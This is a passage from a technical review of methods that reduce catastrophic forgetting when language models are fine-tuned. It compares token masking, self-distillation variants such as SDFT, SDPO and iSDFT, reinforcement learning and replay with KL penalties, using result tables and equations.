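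The threshold $\tau$ was usually 2.5, so training skipped every token that the base model had given a probability below 0.4. These made up 20–24% of the tokens and stayed in the input as context for later tokens.

The table compares this with three other kinds of label. Scores are relative to the original model's, so a fall from 50 to 45 appears as −10%. "Other tasks" is the average score on four tests that the training didn't target.

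| Labels | Llama 3 8B trained on coding: other tasks | Coding | Gemma 2 2B trained on maths: other tasks | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −34.7% | −2.2% | −36.7% | −22.8% |
| Human, rewritten by the model | −5.3% | −9.6% | −14.1% | −28.8% |
| Model's own correct answers | +3.1% | +1.6% | −1.7% | +9.1% |
| Human, unlikely tokens skipped | −0.2% | +3.2% | −2.9% | +7.8% |

Skipping tokens preserved performance on the other tasks about as well as training on the model's own answers, which took hours or days to generate and check. Labels can therefore limit forgetting even if the model didn't write them. Rewriting the human answers also reduced forgetting but, unlike in Yang and colleagues' experiments, worsened performance on the trained task.

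When Wu and colleagues trained Gemma on coding, its scores on other tasks fell by 38%, mostly because of very unlikely tokens. Skipping only the 6% of tokens with a probability below about one in a thousand reduced the drop to 3%. But skipping a random quarter of the tokens reduced it to 9%, and skipping the most likely quarter reduced it to 8%. The explanation correctly predicts that unlikely tokens matter most, but not that skipping a random quarter or the most likely quarter would help so much.

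The masked models may also have forgotten little because they learned little. Llama 3's 3.2% gain in coding amounts to seven more problems out of 378. That could be chance, because in a related experiment, a run whose weight change Wu and colleagues list as zero scored 2.2% above the original model. Masking limits learning because the loss skips whatever the model finds unlikely. It would skip the lower-case "dear", so the model would keep its capitals, but it would also skip a surprising fact.

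### Mixing two versions of the model

*MIXSD* (2026) addresses this problem directly, with training data made of invented facts that no model could know. It defines forgetting as the increase in loss on a reference distribution, which stands for the base model's own behaviour:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\Phi_{\text{tuned}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\Phi_0), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log P_\Phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

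If the answers $y$ are samples from the base model, the difference is the average of $\log P_{\Phi_0}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\Phi_{\text{tuned}}}(y \mid x)$, which is the KL divergence from the base model to the tuned one. By this definition, a tuned model that gives equally correct but shorter answers has forgotten something. The experiments, however, measure forgetting by test scores.

The method builds each label one token at a time, using the base model with two prompts. One prompt includes the correct answer, and the other contains only the question. Both prompts are followed by the label so far. The next token comes from the model's predictions under the first prompt with probability $1-\lambda$, and under the second with probability $\lambda$. Suppose the answer is that an invented person works at an invented company. The two sets of predictions will be largely the same for the ordinary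 words, so it makes little difference which one supplies them, but they will differ on the company's name. With $\lambda = 0.3$, about 70% of the labels start the right name and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, so the right name remains the most probable.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of invented facts the model recalled after training, and the second is its average score on five general tests of maths, coding and knowledge. The models are three sizes of Qwen3.

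| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0% / 56.5% | 0% / 82.6% | 0% / 72.2% |
| Original answers | 99% / 14.3% | 100% / 43.2% | 100% / 46.1% |
| Informed version only ($\lambda = 0$) | 96% / 8.6% | 99% / 76.4% | 100% / 66.7% |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 100% / 39.9% | 94% / 74.3% | 99% / 70.0% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 97% / 40.3% | 89% / 77.5% | 97% / 72.4% |
| $\lambda = 0.7$ | 71% / 36.1% | 85% / 79.9% | 73% / 70.8% |

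The setting $\lambda = 0$ is close to the rewriting version of SDFT without the answer check. It prevented most of the forgetting in the two larger models but made forgetting worse in the smallest, which may have been too weak to do more than copy the answer it was shown. Adding tokens from the uninformed version helped the smallest model a great deal. At $\lambda = 0.7$, most labels no longer started with the right name, and recall fell, as we would expect.

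The wrong answers help to separate changed behaviour from lost knowledge. After the smallest model trained on original answers from a larger set of invented facts, 50.7% of its errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, mentioned invented people or places irrelevant to the question. Another 48.0% were short, template-like answers without reasoning, and only 0.4% were coherent but mistaken attempts. The model was mostly failing to attempt the questions, so its score is a poor measure of how much it still knew. With mixed labels, at least 71% of the errors were real attempts.

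### Size and direction of the change

Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar labels cause forgetting because they move the parameters further. The *MIXSD* experiments contradict this. Across about 40 saved models of each size, the distance that the parameters had moved correlated only weakly with forgetting (0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for the three sizes). A measure of direction did better. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in parameter $i$, $F_i$ is an estimate of how strongly the base model's predictions depend on that parameter, and $d$ is the number of parameters, the measure is

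$$R = \frac{\sum_i F_i \Delta_i^2 \,\big/\, \sum_i \Delta_i^2}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i F_i}$$

A value of $R$ above 1 means that training concentrated its changes on sensitive parameters. The correlations between $R$ and forgetting were 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the experimenters estimated the sensitivities on examples from the same five tests they used to measure forgetting.

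Wu and colleagues' results for Gemma are consistent with this. Training it on human coding answers changed its weights by almost the same amount as training it on rewritten ones (5.69 and 5.78 on their scale), but its scores on other tasks fell by 38% with the human answers and 3% with the rewritten ones. Unlikely tokens seem to cause forgetting, but probably more because of which parameters they change than how much they change them.

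### Softer targets and gentler training

A method from October 2026 keeps the human wording and changes only how strictly the model must copy it. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) show a slowly updated copy of the model the correct answer $y$ and record its probabilities for every possible next token as it goes through that answer. The model in training, which sees only the question, learns to match them:

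$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\bar{\Phi}}(\,\cdot \mid x, y, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, P_{\Phi}(\,\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\bar{\Phi}$ stands for the copy's parameters. If the human wrote "weight" where "mass" would be equally good, the copy may give some probability to both, whereas with an ordinary label "mass" counts as wrong. The table shows results after training on a tool-use dataset. "General" is the average score on five tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

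| Model | Tool use, ordinary labels | Tool use, soft targets | General, before training | General, ordinary labels | General, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.9% | 71.1% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.9% | 65.0% | 63.6% | 60.8% | 61.2% |

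Soft targets helped the models learn but hardly reduced forgetting, and Zhu and colleagues call the gains in retention modest. This is probably because the copy has seen the human answer and so predicts its style too. If a transcript begins with "dear", a copy that has just read it will give "dear" a high probability, and the model will still learn the convention. Soft targets only make the model a little less certain of the human style, which rewriting removes from the labels.

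All these comparisons also depend on training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on human coding answers, its other scores fell by 34.7%. With a learning rate 200 times smaller, they fell by only 1.6%, and coding improved slightly. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) focuses on this effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary labels with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. On chemistry questions, the settings that best balanced learning and retention raised the score by 34.6 points and lowered the score on a broad set of general tests by 1.4. The settings that raised the chemistry score most added another 2.2 points but lowered the general score by a further 7.1.

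Most of the losses were on tests that require the model to write something, such as code or a response in a required format. Multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable, as in Yang and colleagues' results two years earlier. Joshi and colleagues also compared runs with severe forgetting to runs without it and found no noticeable difference in how far the parameters had moved.

Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for original and rewritten answers, so gentler training might have prevented some of the damage that rewriting prevented on Llama 2. But gentler training didn't always work. On US bar exam questions, Joshi and colleagues' best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, and keeping the loss under 3 points reduced the gain to 7.3. Rewritten answers would help most on a task like this, if the base model understands the law well enough to restate the answers correctly.

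## Using the model as its own teacher during training

Rewriting SDFT sets every label before training begins, so the labels stay the same while the model changes. In on-policy SDFT, a separate method with the same name, the model instead answers each question itself during training, and a copy of the model that can see a demonstration corrects the answer token by token. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues designed it for models that have to learn several tasks in turn without losing the earlier ones (*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, 2026).

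### Student and teacher

The copy that learns is the student, and it sees only the question $x$. The teacher also sees a demonstration $c$, which is a good answer to the same question from a person or another model. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the question, the demonstration and the student's answer. At each position in that answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
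3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's.

The prompt asks the teacher for "a response of your own", so that it uses the demonstration without repeating it word for word.

If $\Phi$ stands for the student's parameters and $\bar{\Phi}$ for the teacher's, the loss in theory is the KL divergence from student to teacher, known as reverse KL:

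$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\Phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{P_\Phi(y \mid x)}{P_{\bar{\Phi}}(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

In this form, the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which an answer earns a higher reward the more the demonstration raises its probability. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from forward KL, which puts the teacher first:

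$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\Phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\bar{\Phi}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, P_\Phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Suppose the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6, while the student gives it 0.02 and puts the rest on one alternative. With forward KL, the gradient on the word's score is $0.02 - 0.6 = -0.58$. With reverse KL, it is only about −0.08, because the gradient is scaled by the student's own probability for the word. A student trained with reverse KL is therefore slow to learn something it hardly ever writes.

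Both gradients are zero wherever the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. If the teacher still predicts "Dear" after reading a lower-case demonstration, on-policy SDFT doesn't make the student less likely to capitalise the word, whereas training on a lower-case label would.

The forward loss is almost the same as Zhu and colleagues' soft-target loss, except that it is computed over the student's own answer instead of a human-written one.

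After each step, the teacher becomes a moving average of recent students:

$$\bar{\Phi} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar{\Phi} + \alpha\,\Phi$$

Shenfeld and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 1% to 5%. A frozen teacher ($\alpha = 0$) gave stable training but worse results, because the teacher was never updated with what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher ($\alpha = 1$) made training unstable.

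### A check on the teacher

The method works only if the demonstration makes the model a better teacher without changing it much in other ways. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which a model reads a description of software tools and must write the correct call to one of them. The model got 42% of the calls right without a demonstration and 100% with one.

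A perfect score is unsurprising when the demonstration contains the correct call, so the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations. They found valid reasoning leading to the call in every one. They then measured how far the teacher's predictions were from the base model's. The KL divergence was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations in the ordinary way, so the teacher could solve the task with about half as much change in its predictions.

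### New skills and general ability

Shenfeld and colleagues trained separate copies of the same model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. They measured general ability as the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the new task, then general ability. For the third row, they followed ordinary fine-tuning with a repair stage that trained the model towards the base model's predictions on general prompts.

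| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.1% / 65.5% | 42.9% / 65.5% | 30.1% / 65.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2% / 53.4% | 63.2% / 56.0% | 35.5% / 60.2% |
| Ordinary, then repair | 66.0% / 60.2% | 63.1% / 63.7% | 35.6% / 62.6% |
| On-policy SDFT | 70.2% / 64.5% | 70.6% / 65.4% | 40.2% / 65.4% |

Models trained with on-policy SDFT learned more on every task and lost at most one point of general ability. After ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, the largest loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length, where the score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 71.7% to 64.6%. As in the experiments on rewriting SDFT, much of the damage was probably to how the model answers rather than to what it knows.

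For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found that such settings can cause much more forgetting than slightly gentler ones. With gentler settings, ordinary fine-tuning could probably have kept more general ability, but it would have lost some accuracy on the new task, where it was already behind.

They also trained one model on all three tasks, one after another. With on-policy SDFT, the model improved on each new task and kept its performance on the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each task dropped once training moved on to the next.

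In another experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After on-policy SDFT, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, it scored 98% after on-policy SDFT and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The benefit depends on how well the base model can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, on-policy SDFT scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, because the student writes an answer at every step.

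*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, suggests that the original tasks favoured self-distillation. It covers two models and five tasks, with 1,200 self-distillation runs. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the most in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, but lowered its scores on general tests by 3 to 21 points. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B on tool use and on chemistry, which Shenfeld and colleagues had used. Most versions of self-distillation still preserved more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning did at the same level of learning.

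### SDPO against GRPO

Reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own answers, is a harder comparison. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, with SDPO, a close relative of on-policy SDFT.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training signal for an answer is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

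$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two answers out of eight are correct, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for those two and −0.6 for the others. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. A human answer is used only to check the result, so its wording can't affect the model. A format can still matter if the checking program requires it.

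SDPO uses a teacher, as on-policy SDFT does, but shows it one of the model's own correct solutions instead of a demonstration. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with a mixture of the two.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on maths, science, tool use and coding in that order. The table shows scores for GRPO and for SDPO with a frozen teacher. The maths test is AIME, an American competition.

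| Test | Base model | GRPO, after maths | GRPO, after all four | SDPO, after maths | SDPO, after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 32.71% | 44.67% | 57.29% | 56.42% | 34.38% |
| Science | 50.54% | 51.33% | 61.85% | 47.36% | 70.71% |
| Tool use | 48.90% | 50.48% | 57.72% | 52.06% | 9.93% |
| Coding | 56.39% | 60.73% | 64.68% | 57.58% | 61.77% |
| Average of ten tests | 61.60% | 64.47% | 69.90% | 64.26% | 52.55% |

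SDPO learned maths faster than GRPO but then lost nearly all its gain, while GRPO kept improving at maths during the later stages. SDPO did keep what it learned in science, where it finished well ahead of GRPO.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain the tool-use result, because the SDPO model got worse at the task while training on it, falling from 48.49% to 37.35%. When Wang and colleagues trained the base model on tool use alone, SDPO raised the score to 55.51%. The earlier stages had evidently left the model unable to improve through the same training.

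GRPO also did better than SDPO on two other models. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, GRPO raised the average from 46.03% to 59.88%, while SDPO finished at 45.62%. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was trained on only three domains, the average fell from 51.61% to 11.63% with SDPO and to zero with ordinary fine-tuning.

### How a copied teacher amplifies a formatting habit

With a teacher that moved towards the student by 5% at each step, SDPO collapsed during the third stage of the four-domain sequence. The average score fell from 55.31% after science to 0.05% after tool use. The model had started to endlessly repeat the command that draws a box around a final answer.

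The prompts for maths and science had asked for the final answer in a box, so this command appeared in almost every answer in the first two stages. Tool use required a different format. Wang and colleagues explain the collapse as a loop:

1. The student writes the box command where it doesn't belong.
2. The teacher, whose parameters largely come from recent students, also gives the command a high probability there.
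3. Training makes the student more likely to write it.
4. The teacher moves towards the new student, and its next corrections support the command more strongly.

The measured difference between student and teacher fell sharply during the collapse. A low loss in this kind of training shows only that the two copies' outputs match, even if both are producing nonsense. GRPO does not have this feedback loop, because its reward comes from a program outside the model, and an answer of endless boxes gets no reward.

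How quickly the teacher updates matters even when training on a single domain. The table shows maths scores after 50 steps of SDPO on maths alone. The middle column gives $(1-\alpha)^{50}$, the weight of the teacher's original parameters in the moving average at the end of training.

| Teacher's rate $\alpha$ | Weight of original parameters | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (frozen) | 100% | 56.42% |
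| 0.5% | 78% | 57.92% |
| 1% | 61% | 56.04% |
| 2% | 36% | 52.71% |
| 5% | 8% | 34.38% |

Wang and colleagues then tested larger, less frequent updates. Ten updates of 5% replace about 40% of the teacher, so they kept the teacher fixed for ten steps at a time, then moved it 40% of the way to the student. This raised the score from 34.38% to 55.00%. Copying the student in full every ten steps gave 57.50%, slightly better than a frozen teacher. The teacher can therefore follow the student closely, as long as it stays fixed for a while between updates.

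Other changes helped less. Leaving a random 75% of the tokens out of the loss raised the average after the third stage from 0.05% to only 23.51%. Replacing tool use with coding as the third stage prevented the complete collapse, but the model's tool-use score still fell to 0.74%.

### Why this doesn't refute on-policy SDFT

Wang and colleagues didn't run on-policy SDFT, and SDPO differs from it in several ways. SDPO's teacher sees the model's own solution, its loss is different, and the main runs trained only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. Final answers are short and nearly all contain a box, so the box command made up a larger share of the training signal than it would have if the loss had covered the whole text. But including the reasoning didn't improve the average after all four stages, which was then 42.84%.

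The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because SDPO used ten times the learning rate and 32 questions per step instead of 8. These settings may have caused some of the extra forgetting. But they don't explain why on-policy SDFT did so much better in its own tests, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates both above and below SDPO's.

The experiments do count against the broader claim that a model will keep its abilities as long as it trains on text it wrote itself, because models trained with SDPO did this and still lost abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy SDFT with several kinds of fine-tuning but not with GRPO, so their results don't show that SDFT preserves abilities as well as reinforcement learning does.

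### Where the retention comes from

In 2025, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued that reinforcement learning forgets little because it tends to find solutions close to the base model. Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about what a teacher adds. Let $P_0$ be the base model's distribution over whole answers, and suppose that it answers correctly with probability $z$. Among all distributions that are correct with some higher probability $s$, the closest to $P_0$ is

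$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{z}\,P_0(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-s}{1-z}\,P_0(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor and keeps their proportions. If a student that matches its teacher has distribution $P_B$ and the same accuracy, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_B \,\|\, P_0) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_B \,\|\, Q) \ge 0$$

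Suppose the base model gives a correct numbered list 30% of the time, a correct single sentence 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest distribution with 90% accuracy has 54% lists and 36% sentences, and its divergence from the base model is 0.37 nats. A teacher shown a one-sentence demonstration might instead give 9% lists and 81% sentences. Its accuracy is also 90%, but its divergence is 0.86 nats. The extra 0.5 nats come entirely from the preference for short answers, which is a labelling convention.

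The theorem doesn't show how large this extra change is in real training, and it would apply equally to a GRPO model whose style drifted. GRPO's advantage is that its reward, if based only on correctness, doesn't systematically favour one style of correct answer over another.

*OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the teacher matters more than who wrote the text. The researchers took pretrained Qwen models that had not been trained to follow instructions and trained each on maths, by either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Each trained model then became the frozen teacher of a student, a fresh copy of the original model. The student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's corrections to them. Another group of students had a teacher that was identical to the original model but could see a reference solution. Each cell shows average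 accuracy on five maths tests, followed by average accuracy on seven other tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% / 49.8% | 31.3% / 51.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.9% / 45.3% | 47.3% / 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.6% / 50.1% | 45.4% / 52.1% |
| On-policy, fine-tuned teacher | 28.3% / 47.1% | 44.3% / 47.2% |
| On-policy, reinforcement-trained teacher | 32.3% / 49.6% | 45.5% / 52.1% |
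| On-policy, teacher shown a solution | 25.5% / 49.4% | 28.3% / 51.3% |

All three groups of on-policy students trained on their own text. The students of fine-tuned teachers forgot, in one case more than the teacher had, while the students of reinforcement-trained teachers hardly forgot at all. The students in the last row, which is closest to on-policy SDFT, kept their general ability but learned no maths, so their retention isn't impressive. Models without instruction training may be poor at using a solution in their prompt, which would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' weak results with their smallest model.

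Xu and colleagues also found that forgetting was more consistently related to changes in a model's predictions on the other tests than to changes in its predictions on maths. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning changed predictions on the other tests by 0.43 units for every unit of change on maths, while reinforcement learning changed them by 0.07. The ToolAlpaca figures of 0.68 and 1.26 nats come from the training task, so they are only indirect evidence about forgetting elsewhere.

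Zuin and colleagues isolated the effect of who writes the training text in self-distillation. The student wrote it in half of their runs, and the teacher wrote it in the other half. The median difference in general ability was less than one point. Zhu and colleagues had found that a similar loss computed on human-written answers hardly reduced forgetting. These results suggest that it helps if a copy of the model writes the text, whether that copy is the student or the teacher. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks.

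The choice between forward and reverse KL divergence had no consistent effect on retention either. On Qwen2.5-7B, general ability was usually about half a point lower with forward KL than with reverse KL, but on the second model, Ministral 3 3B, it was no lower.

### When the teacher's corrections stay local

Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove in *Learning without Overwriting* that self-distillation can avoid forgetting entirely in a simplified model of reasoning. They represent reasoning as a route through a network of states, which are grouped into clusters. Moving within a cluster is a trivial step, such as rearranging an equation, and moving between clusters is an essential one. In their version of self-distillation, the teacher gets a hint that lists only the essential steps. Training then changes the student's choices only at the states where those steps begin. Ordinary fine-tuning changes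 the student's choices at every state on the demonstrated route, so it overwrites any trivial steps that an earlier task needed.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the base model already handles the trivial steps well and that tasks conflict only over those steps. It also assumes a sparse hint, whereas the teacher in on-policy SDFT receives a complete demonstration, including its wording. A labelling convention is much like a trivial step in the proof's setup, so the theorem covers the case in which the teacher provides no information about conventions.

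Uemura and Suzuki also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. They changed the teacher's predictions only at points where the student had gone wrong, and limited each change to 0.1 nats. The model kept its algebra score, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it sharply. This supports the idea that small, local corrections protect earlier learning, but the experiment didn't test teachers that read whole demonstrations.

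*iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) limits the teacher's influence in a more general way. On-policy SDFT pushes the student all the way to the teacher's probabilities at every position. Khamis and colleagues instead use a target $Q_t$ between the student's distribution $P_t$ and the teacher's distribution $T_t$:

$$Q_t(v) \propto P_t(v)^{1-\lambda_t}\, T_t(v)^{\lambda_t}$$

With $\lambda_t = 1$, this is ordinary on-policy SDFT. In the earlier example, where the student gave a word a probability of 0.02 and the teacher gave it 0.6, $\lambda_t = 0.5$ would set a target of about 0.15. The method sets how much information the target should take from the teacher at each position, then finds the $\lambda_t$ that gives that amount.

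Small steps can still add up to a large change, because the student is a moving reference point. Khamis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the frozen base model:

$$\ell_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t) + \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, P_t)$$

Across two tasks, four models trained this way learned more than with on-policy SDFT in seven of eight cases and the same amount in the other. Their general test scores stayed within half a point of the base model's 73% of the time, compared with 52% for the best alternative. On-policy SDFT seems to change the models more than necessary.

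### Whether a demonstration's convention still leaks through

A teacher that is given a demonstration can learn its conventions as well as its content, and pass both on. Zuin and colleagues show that this can happen with conventions that the question doesn't mention. In one of their tasks, all numbers are in base nine, which only the demonstration reveals, so the answer to $(153 - 140) + (-3 - (-2 - (-8)))$ is 3 instead of 4. In another, all compass directions are rotated by 90 degrees.

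Students did learn these conventions, but how well depended on the teacher. On the base-nine task, Qwen2.5-7B gained 42 points more with a teacher that moved at the best rate than with a frozen one, while losing only 0.6 points of general ability. The same loop that amplified the box command probably explains this gain. Once the student begins to write in base nine, the teacher moves towards the student and assigns base nine a higher probability. At a rate of 25%, the model did no better on any of the five tasks than it had before training, and sometimes did worse.

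On the two tasks with hidden conventions, students also learned about eight points more when the teacher wrote the text than when they wrote it themselves. A student that writes its own text rarely produces the new convention, so the teacher has few chances to reinforce it. Combining a frozen teacher with student-written text should therefore transfer the least of a convention that contradicts the base model's habits. The trainer can't rely on this, however, because a model may pick up a harmless choice of style more easily than base nine, which also changes which answer is correct.

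Another reason to expect less leakage on student-written text is that language models tend to keep to the style of the text so far. Suppose the demonstration is in lower case without punctuation, but the student has already written "Dear me, why". The teacher is then likely to continue with capitals and punctuation. The demonstration should have its strongest influence at the first token, before the student has written anything.

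Shenfeld and colleagues found that their student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", even though the students had been given no text or example. They had copied these openings from the teacher. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely removed the openings without reducing accuracy.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect with fine-tuned teachers, which had picked up openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" from the reference answers. The untrained students hardly ever began that way. Such an unwanted convention can interfere with learning the task. When the researchers ignored the teacher's feedback on the first token, the students' maths accuracy rose by 3.36 points on average, and their scores on other tests changed by at most 0.53 points.

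Answer length provides the most direct evidence about a demonstration's own style. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which normally reasons at length, on medical answers without reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| On-policy SDFT | 43.7% | 4,180 |

Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the answers by 29%, and on-policy SDFT shortened them by 9%. The teacher seems to have kept the model from learning most of the convention of answering briefly. The 9% reduction could mean that the model still learned some of the convention, or that it had become better at medicine and needed less reasoning.

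The IFEval scores support the same conclusion. After training on chemistry, on-policy SDFT scored 66.8%, far above the 35.3% of ordinary fine-tuning but 7.5 points below the base model. After training on each of the other two tasks, it scored only about two points below the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues also struggled to use the method to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, so the method seems to limit large changes of style even when the trainer wants them.

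A trainer can check for leakage before training by giving the teacher some questions with lower-case demonstrations and counting the capitals in its answers. If the teacher leaves out capitals, the student may learn to leave them out too. The trainer could then train the student once with a frozen teacher and once with a moving one, and count the capitals in its answers to unrelated questions after each run. These counts would show how much of the convention had passed into the student's parameters.

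## Protecting behaviour that the new training data never exercise

Rewriting SDFT and on-policy SDFT both change what a model learns to write in reply to the new training questions. If those questions are all about chemistry, neither method's loss measures how the model writes a letter. An update that improves the chemistry answers can make the letters worse without raising the loss at all. A trainer can guard against this by adding a second loss, which compares the model with its base on other inputs:

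$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\Phi_0}(\,\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\Phi}(\,\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the collection of other inputs and $\lambda$ sets their weight. The second term is zero when training starts, because the model is still identical to its base, and grows as the model's predictions on $R$ drift from the base model's. A good $R$ is hard to find, since few trainers have the data that the base model learned from.

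### Recording the old model's outputs

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) uses the new task's own inputs as $R$. Suppose an image classification network that recognises 365 kinds of scene has to learn 200 species of bird. Before training, the method runs the network on every bird photograph and records the probability it gives each scene. It then adds a second output layer for the birds and trains the network to name the bird with the new layer while reproducing the recorded scene probabilities with the old one, which requires no photographs of scenes.

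They also took the square root of each probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1, so that unlikely scenes would count for more. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Other ways of comparing the outputs worked about as well.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost on its old task. Joint training, which mixes in the old images and labels, is the standard to aim for.

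| Old task, then new task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects, then everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes, then birds | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet objects, then handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The recorded outputs prevented about half of the loss in the first two cases and little more than a quarter in the third. Li and Hoiem had expected a poor result for the digits. The probabilities that a network assigns to dog breeds for an image of a handwritten 7 contain little information about how it tells a terrier from a spaniel, so keeping them steady does little to protect that ability.

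### Text sampled from the model itself

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can write its own inputs, but early methods that used a model's outputs to preserve its behaviour still needed people to supply the questions. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *Role Prompting Guided Domain Adaptation with General Capability Preserve*, collected 100,000 general instructions, had the base model answer them, and mixed the answers into training data on medicine, law and finance. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a chatbot's answers out of ten. The chatbot Vicuna-7B scored 6.23 before this training, 4.57 after training on the specialist data alone, and 5.68 with its own answers mixed in. Adding a different opening prompt for each field raised the score to 6.11. These prompts are similar to the markers that indicate which convention a recogniser should apply.

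Some of the damage was probably to style, since each answer in the legal training set was a single symbol. Two Chinese models did worse on seven of eleven specialist tests with the self-generated answers than without them.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, generated replay text without instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For the replay text, they gave the original chat model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. Despite its chat training, the model wrote the kind of text it had originally learned from, such as the start of a report on a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

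The measure of forgetting was the average score on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score, and a KL penalty on the replay text almost completely prevented the drop. The penalty worked equally well on documents from the training data of another model, OLMo 3.

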